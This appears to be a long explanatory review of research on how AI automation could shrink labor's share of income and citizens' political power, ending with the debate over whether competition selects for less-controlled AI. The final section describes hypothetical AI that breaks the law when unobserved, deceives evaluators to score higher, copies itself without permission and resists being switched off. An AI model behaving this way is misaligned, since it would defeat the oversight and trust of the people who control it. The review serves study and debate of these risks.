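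These wage results depend heavily on how readily savers and foreign investors provide new capital. In the main version, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. Korinek and colleagues chose this number partly by judgment, so they also tried others. If the stock grows by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the average wage ends up 30.1% higher. The labor share is less sensitive, falling to 41% in the first case and 49% in the second.

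The paper also reports a survey of 10,980 US adults from August 2026. It asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new job. Answers varied widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time on a task suited to it and 49% expecting it to cut the time at least in half. Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and a labor share of 57.2%. The survey shows which inputs the public finds plausible, but that isn't evidence that the inputs are right.

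Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and do not call them predictions. They leave out catastrophic risks and political economy (how economic and political power affect each other). Like the models of full automation, their model has no government that decides whether to pay a compensating transfer. The scenarios stop at 2030 mainly because the model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

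### Where the elasticity of 0.5 comes from

All three scenarios set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed the same value in 2022, based on a 2019 estimate by Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. The scenarios apply it to much finer substitutions, down to the choice between having one more contract reviewed and one more patient examined. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. They report that Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive a bound on the task elasticity from evidence on the elasticity between capital and labor, and assume a value even lower than 0.5.

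A bound of this kind is possible because firms can respond to higher wages both by shifting spending between tasks and by automating some tasks. The elasticity between capital and labor reflects both responses, but the task elasticity reflects only the first, so in a task-based model the task elasticity should be lower.

The paper's robustness checks vary the supply of capital and the speed at which wages adjust, but they keep σ at 0.5. Its formula for the labor share allows a rough check of σ as well. If the return on capital stays constant, the extreme scenario gives these results:

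| Elasticity between tasks | Labor share in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 24% |

If tasks are complements, the exact elasticity matters fairly little for these scenarios. It would matter much more if tasks were substitutes, because buyers would shift their spending toward whatever AI had made cheap.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, studies a different elasticity, the one between labor and AI capital. His model also lets households decide how much to save and how many children to have, and raising children takes time away from work. Better AI raises wages in this model unless labor and AI are very easy to substitute for each other. Yango calls the elasticity needed to reverse this result empirically implausible because it is well above standard estimates. That argument is reasonable for the technology behind those estimates,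 which still needed people for most tasks, but it has less force against a model of full automation, where people and machines are perfect substitutes by assumption.

### A taste for human work

Even if machines could do everything, people might still want some things from other people. Someone who buys a concert ticket may be paying partly for the fact that the performers are human. The economist Philip Trammell examines this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) and starts with a consumer whose satisfaction is

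u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services. The formula seems to favor machines, because their goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only up to 1, and the consumer can live well without any human services.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. If L stays at 1, labor's share of spending is

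labor share = e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + 10K × e^(−K))

| Machine-made goods (K) | Satisfaction from one more unit | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 29% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 99% |

One more unit of human services is worth about 0.37 in every row because the supply of people does not grow. Once K exceeds 1, the price of machine-made goods falls faster than their quantity rises, so total spending on them shrinks. At K = 10, the consumer has ten times as many machine-made goods as at K = 1 but spends about a thousandth as much on them in total, relative to the price of human services.

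The example also shows how assuming a constant elasticity can mislead. In this economy, the labor share falls from 29% to 9% as K rises from 0.1 to 1, then starts rising as soon as K passes 1. A formula with a constant elasticity, fitted only to the period of decline, would predict that the share keeps falling toward zero.

Human services are also a luxury in this example, so people spend a larger share of their budget on them as they get richer. With K = 5 and L = 1 per person, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys only machine-made goods. A person with an average budget spends about half of it on human services, and a very rich person spends around five-sixths.

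Standard growth models exclude this outcome through two simplifications. First, they have a single kind of output, which people either consume or turn into new capital, so if human work is essential for output, it is also essential for building machines. But machines could build more machines without human help while people still want human musicians. Trammell suggests separate production functions for capital and consumption to allow for this. Second, they assume that people divide their budgets in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor, so nothing can be a luxury.

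### Why the share might fall anyway

Trammell still thinks the labor share will probably approach zero. Minerals, natural beaches and patented goods will also stay scarce, and spending could move to them instead of to human work. In the United States, mining accounts for 1.2% of GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation combined.

Some machine-made goods may also keep their value however many there are. An army's equipment is useful mainly if it beats the other side's, so both sides can keep buying more without ever having enough. Lawsuits and advertising can work the same way, although spending more on lawyers might stop helping once both sides have made their best case. Philanthropy could have no natural limit either. Trammell imagines a donor who uses her capital to create happy artificial minds and values each additional one as much as the last. If even one such person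 kept accumulating capital, the labor share could go to zero.

Human services also take time to enjoy, and better machine-made alternatives make that time more costly. Trammell represents this with another formula:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is now the fraction of the consumer's time spent with something human-made, and N is the quality of what machines offer. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1, the consumer gets more from an hour with machines than from an hour with people, and chooses no human services even if they are free. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver. Trammell expects that some of them would turn down a human driver at any price.

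His most important argument concerns new products. In the example with u, machine-made goods lose their value because the consumer gets more and more of the same goods, but in real economies people keep inventing new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unaware of cars and smartphones, which no number of horses can replace, could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Original Coca-Cola made up more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, mostly because other companies developed new drinks. If intelligent machines can invent new uses for machines, capital may never become as plentiful, relative to what people want from it, as it does in the example.

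Trammell supports this with Hubmer's 2023 study of 362 kinds of goods in the US economy. Hubmer found both forces that could keep the labor share up. Capital goods became cheaper relative to consumption goods, and richer people spent more of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labor to make. The labor share still fell, because new technology made capital useful in more ways.

The study shows that new uses for capital can outweigh a taste for labor-intensive goods, and that they did so in recent US history. It cannot show how strongly people prefer human work for its own sake, since people bought haircuts and nursing from other people mainly because no machine could provide them. Trammell notes that labor is the main exception to his rule that inventors find substitutes for whatever is scarce, and he attributes this to human abilities that machines lacked. No one can yet observe how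 much of the exception would remain if machines had those abilities. He grants that people might always pay at least as much to watch human football players as to watch robots.

The spending of today's rich is also an uncertain guide to what everyone will buy later. In a discussion on the newsletter aleximas, one commenter objects to using billionaires' budgets this way. He argues that the spending of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would not have shown how much an American with $40,000 spends on "human touch" in 2026. Rich people in medieval England could buy only the goods of their time.

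A high labor share would not necessarily mean that most people earn a good living from work. Forethought's essay points out that a few top entertainers could collect nearly all the remaining wages. The typical worker's share of income would then shrink almost as it does in the models of full automation.

### What present data can narrow

In February 2026, *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) put the US labor share at 53.8%, the lowest since records began. The scenarios for 2030 start from a conventional value of 60%. Published levels depend on the method of measurement, such as how statisticians treat self-employment income, so changes within a single series are more informative than comparing these two figures.

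The labor share's record low is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because much of the decline came before current AI systems. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as relatively muted. They note that the labor share fell only slightly more in the four decades after 1980 than it does between 2026 and 2030 in their substantial scenario, where it loses four points. A 15-point drop by 2030, as in the extreme scenario, would be easy to distinguish from that trend.

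Researchers can also measure most of the scenarios' inputs directly. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI can affect 14% of human work and that people use it for a tenth of that, so AI does about 1.4% of the total. Repeating these measurements each year would show which scenario the economy is closest to. Korinek and colleagues expect this to become clearer within a year or two, since the scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027.

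New tasks for people are harder to forecast. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987 but replaced only about half of what automation took away from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario assumes that the 1987–2017 rate continues, and the extreme scenario assumes that new tasks stop appearing. Data on new occupations could reveal such a change, but only after it had begun.

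Data from present economies give limited evidence about the elasticity between capital and labor, because these economies change too little. If capital per worker rises by 10%, the two-input formula gives a labor share of 60.6% at an elasticity of 0.8 and 59.5% at 1.25. Many other things can move the labor share by a percentage point. The gap widens to 83% at an elasticity of 0.8 and 37% at 1.25 only when capital is a hundred times as plentiful as it is now.

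No economy has yet had machines that build more machines without human labor, or machines that invent most of its new products. The taste for human work is already partly observable, because machines have overtaken people in a few activities. Chess programs play far better than any grandmaster, but people still spend more to watch humans play. However, the whole US arts, entertainment and recreation sector pays less than 0.6% of GDP in wages. To keep the labor share at 60% on its own, this kind of spending would have to become about a hundred times as large a part of the economy.

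## From lost income to lost political influence

Growth models describe how income is divided between workers and owners of capital, but they cannot show whether people who earn a small share of that income also lose political influence. Gradual disempowerment depends on that loss of influence, because a population without wages but in full control of its government could tax the owners of the machines and live well.

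Retired people are a reason to doubt that lost income automatically leads to lost political influence. They earn no wages, yet they vote in large numbers and governments hesitate to cut their pensions. But they live in countries where most other adults still work, pay taxes and could serve in the army, and no one has observed a democracy in which almost everyone is in a pensioner's position.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cautiously argues that if the labor share shrinks a great deal and nobody redistributes, the gains from growth go mostly to owners of capital and land, and hard work no longer helps anyone else catch up. This argument concerns relative wealth. Showing that wealth leads to control of the government requires a separate argument.

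### A state that needs its people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes that argument without equations. It starts from the premise that states need their citizens, so even dictators have to keep a good share of the population content.

Governments need their citizens partly for tax revenue. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' earnings does better if they are healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If most revenue came from the profits of AI systems, the government would have more reason to look after those systems than schools. Governments also need people to do the state's work. Officials and judges apply rules with some discretion, and they can object to a policy or quietly fail to carry it out.

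Soldiers and police limit a government in two ways. They can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that badly mistreats the groups they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it grew. Kulveit and colleagues regard revolution as the population's last resort, so the loss of these limits is the most serious one they list.

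States would automate because rival states do, and because software is cheaper than officials and does not take bribes. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what existing laws mean.

Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state would also reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a precedent, since it used its money for decades to influence both policy and public opinion. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. The state might regulate culture in response, but that would give it more power over what citizens believe.

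The usual remedy for a falling labor share, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, has the same problem. People would come to depend on the government for their living at the same time as it stops relying on them for revenue. Redistribution can fix the economic problem only if citizens keep control of the government.

The argument is incomplete where elections still work, because politicians who need votes have to please voters even if the government does not need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a government would lose less by rolling back citizens' rights than it would today. That explains how a government could do so without serious consequences, but not who would want to or when the attempt would succeed.

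Past changes in the labor share provide little evidence about whether people lose political influence when they lose income. Kulveit and colleagues describe the US share as stable at around 60% for more than a century, but official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) show it falling from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Americans kept the vote throughout, but a drop of nine points is small compared with a fall to near zero, and many other things changed American politics in those years.

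### Which future the wage chart depicts

*Gradual Disempowerment* contains one economic chart, in which wages rise for a while, then collapse shortly before machines take over the last human tasks. The caption credits simulations by Korinek and Suh, whose figure has four panels. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, traces the chart to the second panel, the baseline AGI scenario, which fits the caption's description.

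In the business-as-usual panel, wages nearly keep pace with output, so the economic cause of disempowerment never appears. In the bout-of-automation panel, wages collapse early and then recover, but workers' political influence may not recover with them. A government that again needed workers' taxes would have a reason to listen to them. By then, however, it might have automated its police and restricted the vote, and higher wages would not reverse those changes.

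Nottingham credits Philip Trammell with a reason to doubt the hopeful panels, which is that high wages give companies a motive to automate the work that earns those wages. Korinek and Suh's simulations leave this out because the speed of automation is set in advance. None of the four panels shows influence over the state. The chart illustrates one possible economic starting point for the political argument.

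### Power defined as income

One way to get from income to power is to define power as income. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, does this with the formula

human economic power = human wages / (human wages + payments for AI labor)

where both terms are totals for the whole economy. He then assumes that human wage rates fall exponentially as AI labor spreads, and that the amounts of human and AI labor always add up to one. When AI does all the work, human labor is zero, so human wages are zero and so is human power. The assumption about wage rates makes no difference to this end point. Even if people could still command a high wage, they would have no power by this measure, because nobody would be working.

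The definition has strange results because it measures economic power by wages and leaves out dividends. If every citizen owned an equal share of the country's AI systems, lived on the dividends and voted on how to run them, their economic power would still be zero.

His journal article, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract* (2025), instead measures economic power by labor's share of total income. The collapse of human economic power then means that the labor share falls to zero, which growth models had already derived. The article also claims to prove that wages fall to zero whenever AI capital grows without limit and can substitute for labor, but the proof works only for a value of the substitution parameter outside the range the production function allows. Within the normal range, the article's own wage formula implies that wages rise without limit while the labor share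 falls to zero, so workers could become richer every year and still count as losing all economic power.

Stiefenhofer also calculates what happens if the government taxes AI income at a rate τ and pays the money out as a basic income. He finds that human power settles at τ/(1 − τ), so a 60% tax would give people 150% of all income, which is impossible. The error comes from counting the transfers in the numerator but not in the denominator. Counting them in both gives τ, so a 60% tax gives people 60% of all income. The corrected result is reasonable, but it takes the tax rate as given, and the political question is who sets that rate. Later in the article, Stiefenhofer models bargaining over redistribution between people and owners of AI capital. He finds that lasting agreements are possible, and that too much concentration of political power can break them.

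### Why elites give up power

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson derive the link between economic position and political power from people's choices. They developed their theory in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and the book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) to explain why small ruling groups in 19th-century Europe gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them.

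Their explanation is the threat of revolution:

1. A small elite controls the government. Most of the time citizens cannot do much about it, but now and then, perhaps in a recession or after a lost war, they can organize a revolt.
2. The elite could buy them off with payments. But once the danger has passed, it has no reason to keep paying, and the citizens know this.
3. Giving citizens the vote solves the problem, because they can then keep redistribution going themselves. To stop it, the elite would need a coup.

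In a simplified version with invented numbers, an economy produces 100 a year, of which the elite takes 60 and citizens earn 40. In a democracy, citizens would vote themselves 70. Each year, there is a 20% chance that citizens can revolt. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing, but permanently destroys part of the economy. Citizens value next year's income at 90% of this year's.

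Without democracy, the most citizens can expect is 70 in years when they could revolt and 40 in all others. In a year of unrest, this prospect is worth as much to them as a steady income of

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) × 70 + (0.9 × 0.8) × 40 = 48.4

The 0.1 is the weight of the current year, and the 0.9 is the weight of all later years, a fifth of which bring unrest. If a revolt would destroy 40% of the economy, it would leave citizens with 60. That is more than the 48.4 they would get from temporary payments but less than the 70 they would get from democracy, so only democracy will prevent a revolt, and the elite concedes it to avoid losing everything. If a revolt would destroy 55%, it would leave citizens with 45, and temporary payments are enough to prevent it.

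AI could change this calculation by cutting what citizens earn and by making revolt more destructive or harder to win. In the table's last column, automation has cut citizens' earnings to 10, which lowers the value of temporary payments from 48.4 to 26.8.

| Part of the economy a revolt would destroy | Citizens' income afterward | Elite's response if citizens earn 40 | Elite's response if citizens earn 10 |
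|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | Democracy | Democracy |
| 55% | 45 | Temporary payments | Democracy |
| 80% | 20 | Nothing | Temporary payments |
| 95% | 5 | Nothing | Nothing |

The elite concedes less further down the table, where the threat of revolt is weaker, but it concedes more in the fourth column than in the third. People who earn 10 have less to lose than people who earn 40, so they will revolt even when it costs more. In this model, a falling labor share on its own strengthens citizens' bargaining position. They lose their influence only if revolt also becomes much more costly, for example because automated forces defend the elite.

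The table leaves out repression, which Acemoglu and Robinson also consider. In the first row, only democracy would satisfy citizens. It leaves the elite with 30, a loss of 30 a year if citizens earn 40 and 60 a year if they earn 10. The elite will prefer to pay for a security force that reliably prevents revolt if the force costs less than democracy. If a human force costs 40 a year, the elite concedes democracy when citizens earn 40 but chooses repression when they earn 10. If an automated force costs 15, the elite chooses repression in both cases. A lower labor share therefore increases both the citizens' incentive to revolt and the elite's incentive to prevent it, and the outcome depends on the cost of the force.

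Most rich countries are already democracies, so for them the relevant danger is a coup. A coup that restored the old division of income would gain the elite 30 a year if citizens earn 40, and 60 a year if citizens earn 10. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated armies could make coups easier, because someone might take control of them by hacking or through instructions an insider hid in the software. A leader already in office could also carry out the coup.

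Automated force may be less dependable than the example assumes. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely on loyalty and fear of punishment, and AI agents feel neither. The ruler would have a force that might slip out of control and a growing number of redundant, angry citizens. In the example, an automated force that cost only 15 but might not obey could be a worse choice for the elite than democracy, and it could also be dangerous for the citizens.

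Citizens might also keep the vote but lose influence because elites change what the public wants. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a formal model in which elites pay to do this. In the model, a single elite gains by pushing society toward maximum polarization, and does so faster as AI makes persuasion cheaper. This requires neither a revolt nor a fall in wages, so treating the labor share as the only warning sign would be a mistake.

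### What oil states can tell us

The closest real examples are rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a precedent. Irwin, Wu and Barez do the same in *Position*, a 2026 argument for taxing the use of AI models. They expect governments that rely on AI revenue to lose interest in their citizens, so they want the tax in place before that happens.

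The political scientist Michael Ross tested the oil link in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its dependence on oil exports five years earlier. He controlled for income, religion, the country's previous score and other factors. Oil dependence as high as Nigeria's or Kuwait's lowered the score by about 1.5 points, and the pattern held beyond the Middle East. Ross also found some support for the idea that governments funded by oil keep the public quiet through low taxes and generous spending, and that they spend more on their armed forces. These mechanisms are close to the ones Kulveit and colleagues describe.

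In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result. Oil producers may differ from other countries in lasting ways unrelated to oil, such as a history of weak government. A dictator who ruins every other industry will also make a country look dependent on oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, with data from as far back as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it grew more dependent on resources. They found no such effect, and in many tests resource wealth went with more democracy.

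In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the long time span hid a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until many governments nationalized the industry and collected the money themselves. They found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after this change but not before it. That fits the theory well, since oil should free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government receives the revenue. But it also means the evidence for the link comes from only a few decades.

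In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes reached a different conclusion about the mechanism. When they compared each dictatorship with itself over time, they found that oil income did help it survive, but by protecting its rulers from rivals who wanted to set up their own dictatorship, not by preventing democracy. Higher military spending may have deterred coups.

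Most of this research concerns dictatorships that stay in power. It offers much less support for the idea that an established democracy will lose its freedoms when the state finds a new source of income. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

Oil states resemble an automated economy because much of their revenue does not depend on most citizens' work. But they still need human soldiers, police and officials, so full automation could make a government much less dependent on its people than oil revenue does. A government can also seize an oil field, whereas AI income may go to companies that operate in many countries and can move their profits. The government might then depend on those companies instead of controlling the money itself.

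People can also be politically dependent without being poor. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens and provide many of them with public jobs, while giving them little say. Irwin, Wu and Barez's claim in *Position* that most citizens of such oil states live in abject poverty is therefore hard to believe. In an automated economy, material comfort would likewise be poor evidence that people still had influence.

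### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual disempowerment scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and none that slows the process down, such as a public that sees what is happening and organizes against it.

Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots of the 1830s. Today's resistance includes hunger strikes against AI companies and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation. Jedlička can imagine political conflict between people who depend on the AI industry for their living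 and those it has displaced. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, has stronger worker protections than the United States and may absorb the shock better.

Fear of a technology can also change how it develops before it arrives. If enough people expect AI to take away their influence, they may force governments to restrict it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a point at which AI progress transforms society.

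The Swing riots offer some evidence that he is right about resistance. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck compared the number of riots within ten kilometers of each English constituency with the results of the 1831 election. Voters who had seen riots nearby were more likely to elect politicians who favored extending the vote, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. This is what Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts. But the act mainly gave the vote to men with property, and most farm laborers had to wait until 1884.

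Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that each institution people might use to defend themselves is under the same pressure. A country that restricts AI to protect its citizens may fall behind one that does not, so the strongest economies could end up in the states where people have the least influence. They also expect automated security forces to make protest less effective. Jedlička criticizes them for assuming this, but he concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades and that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before any revolt.

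Both sides should consider when the resistance takes place. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, and the rioters of 1830 frightened voters in a country without automated police. In the numerical example, citizens who earn 40 can win democracy when a revolt would destroy 40% of the economy but get nothing when it would destroy 80%. If AI steadily increases the share that a revolt would destroy, the same protest achieves less each year. Resistance could therefore stop gradual disempowerment if it came early, but people have the strongest motive to revolt after they have lost their income, when it may be too late.

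## The argument that competition selects for less-controlled AI

Models of growth and politics treat AI as a tool and focus on who gains from owning it. Competition may also affect what kind of AI exists. According to selection arguments, it favors less-controlled AI, meaning AI that acts with less human supervision or fewer human-imposed limits than its rivals. The best-known version of this argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. He expects the most influential future AI agents to be selfish even if many developers try to build safe ones.

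### From variation to selfishness

Natural selection does not depend on genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all of them:

1. Variation: AI systems differ from one another, because companies adapt them to different tasks and give them different goals and limits.
2. Retention: new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers modify old versions, reuse data and designs that worked, and imitate competitors.
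3. Differential fitness: some types of system spread more than others. Fitness is the rate at which a type gets copied, kept or expanded, relative to other types.

These conditions imply only that some traits will spread. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires that competition be strong enough to override developers' intentions and that the traits that spread be selfish.

He describes how competition might do this inside a company. Managers check everything the AI produces, then stop after months without a mistake. Later they give it open-ended goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same fall behind. Limits on behavior are also a disadvantage, because an AI that will never break the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught. The two may behave identically for months, but the second does better whenever breaking the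 law would help and nobody would notice.

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behavior that helps an AI's design spread at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI intends anything. The definition is broad enough to include an AI that takes over someone's job. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and his co-authors also count an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand.

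Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons animals cooperate would lead AI to cooperate with us. Animals return favors, but people will have little to offer once AI does everything better. Many animals also make sacrifices for their relatives, but AI systems are far more closely related to each other than to us. And a group that included people would not outcompete one made up entirely of AI.

Hendrycks is certain that some selection will occur but leaves open how strong it will be. He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play, and language models have picked up abilities that nobody planned. This history shows that developers will accept a system they understand less if it performs better. It is weaker evidence that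 they would accept one that disobeys them, since disobedience usually makes a product worse for the buyer.

### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Hendrycks makes his argument in words, but its core takes only one equation. Suppose less-controlled AI spreads 5% faster than controlled AI in each round, where a round is the time from one generation of systems to the next. After *t* rounds,

less-controlled / controlled = starting ratio × 1.05^t

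If less-controlled AI starts with a 1% share, the ratio is 1 to 99. It reaches 1 to 1 when 1.05^t equals 99, which takes about 94 rounds. After another 94 rounds, less-controlled AI has a 99% share.

Suppose that people find and remove a fraction *d* of the less-controlled systems in each round. Each round then multiplies the ratio by 1.05 × (1 − *d*), so the ratio falls if *d* exceeds 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. Removing 10% per round would bring less-controlled AI from half of all systems back to 1% in about 81 rounds.

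| Advantage per round | Rounds from a 1% share to half | Time at four rounds a year | Removal rate that reverses the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 115 years | 1.0% |
| 5% | 94 | 24 years | 4.8% |
| 20% | 25 | 6 years | 16.7% |

The length of a round matters as much as the size of the advantage. Lo and Zhao (2026) assume in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that a cycle of training and deployment takes three months to a year. Hendrycks thinks AI systems able to modify themselves could go through several generations in minutes, which would leave people very little time to notice a trend and reverse it.

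Removal also has to be accurate. If people remove 8% of less-controlled systems but mistakenly remove 4% of controlled ones, the ratio still grows by a factor of 1.05 × 0.92/0.96, or about 1.006.

Nobody has measured the competitive advantage of less-controlled AI. That would require comparing how quickly customers adopt systems that differ only in how much people control them. The advantage could be negative if customers prefer AI they can control.

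### When developers redesign each generation

The calculation assumes that each system passes on its traits unchanged. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, drops this assumption. Hendrycks cites it as the formal basis for his three conditions. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that amounts to

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

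Here z is any trait, such as a system's freedom from human supervision on a scale from 0 to 10, and z′ is the average of that trait among the system's successors. A system's fitness is f, and the average fitness is f̄. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if systems with more of the trait spread faster. The last average is the transmission term, which measures how successors differ from their predecessors and gives more weight to systems with more successors.

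Suppose half of all AI systems score 4 for freedom from supervision and half score 6, so the average is 5. The systems that score 6 spread 5% faster, so 51.2% of the next generation descends from them. Selection alone raises the average to 5.024. But suppose developers also add safeguards to every new version, which lower its score by 0.1. The total change is then

0.024 − 0.1 = −0.076

The average falls to about 4.92 even though less-controlled systems still spread faster. One redesign cancels about four rounds of selection. If developers instead loosen safeguards to keep up with rivals, and every score rises by 0.1, the average rises by 0.124, and only a fifth of that comes from selection.

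The Price equation is true of any population by definition, so we cannot use it alone to determine whether either of its terms is positive. It does show that Lewontin's conditions are not enough to predict where AI is heading. When engineers rework every generation, the result depends mostly on what they are trying to achieve, including in response to rival developers.

AI systems may eventually do this redesign themselves. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each system's successors get, but the systems design those successors. Fitness does not necessarily rise, because a successful system may design poor successors. One system's line might triple in the first round and then stop growing, while another's stays the same size for a round and then doubles in each of the next four. After five rounds, the first line is 3 times its original size and the second is 16 times.

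Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants like itself. Whether this benefits people depends on what they reward. Suppose evaluators' scores are the sum of a system's real ability and whatever it gains by deceiving them. A system with an ability of 80 that gains 10 through deception then beats an honest system with an ability of 85. Harris finds that evolution under these conditions produces both ability and deception, and suggests rewarding performance on objective tests rather than human impressions.

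### Breeding or natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are friendly and obedient, because when dogs attack humans, people kill them or stop them from breeding.

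Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, variations are small, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody chooses who reproduces. AI development is far from these cases. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, and companies borrow each other's ideas, so a system inherits from more than its own predecessors. Most importantly, people decide which systems to build and release.

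Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, but current AI systems are fully domesticated. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he shows that AI meets a broad definition, which includes breeding, and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

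Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems for their ability to kill, as some people breed dogs to fight, but it would still want them to obey. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that even hostile states gain nothing from AI that pursues its own aims. He also notes that current selection often favors caution, with some chatbots so cautious that users complain they are boring.

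Competition between companies does not have to make products more dangerous either. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider unsafe. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its makers do not fully understand it. However, farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding inheritance, although a crop such as potatoes occasionally turned poisonous.

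The dispute resumed in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry welcomes this distinction as close to his own but argues that the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest. They all agree that if AI systems copied themselves without permission and competed for computing power, blind selection would take over and systems that resisted being switched off would spread. Müller and his co-authors therefore want AI reproduction to stay under central human control, which, according to a statement from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, must be "absolute and complete".

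### How a careful breeder can lose

Control over AI reproduction is currently decentralized and incomplete, and many competing companies breed AI. Hendrycks anticipates the domestication objection in an appendix, arguing that people choose AI under pressure and mostly select whatever keeps them competitive. If one developer breeds selfish traits out of its systems, another can still build systems that are more selfish and fitter.

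Suppose a careful company has 90% of the market and removes every less-controlled system from its products. A careless company has the other 10% and sells only less-controlled AI, which lets it grow 5% faster per round. The careless company reaches half the market after 45 rounds, even though neither company's AI changes and no system escapes human control. Each company fully controls which AI systems it sells, but competition between the companies makes less-controlled AI more common.

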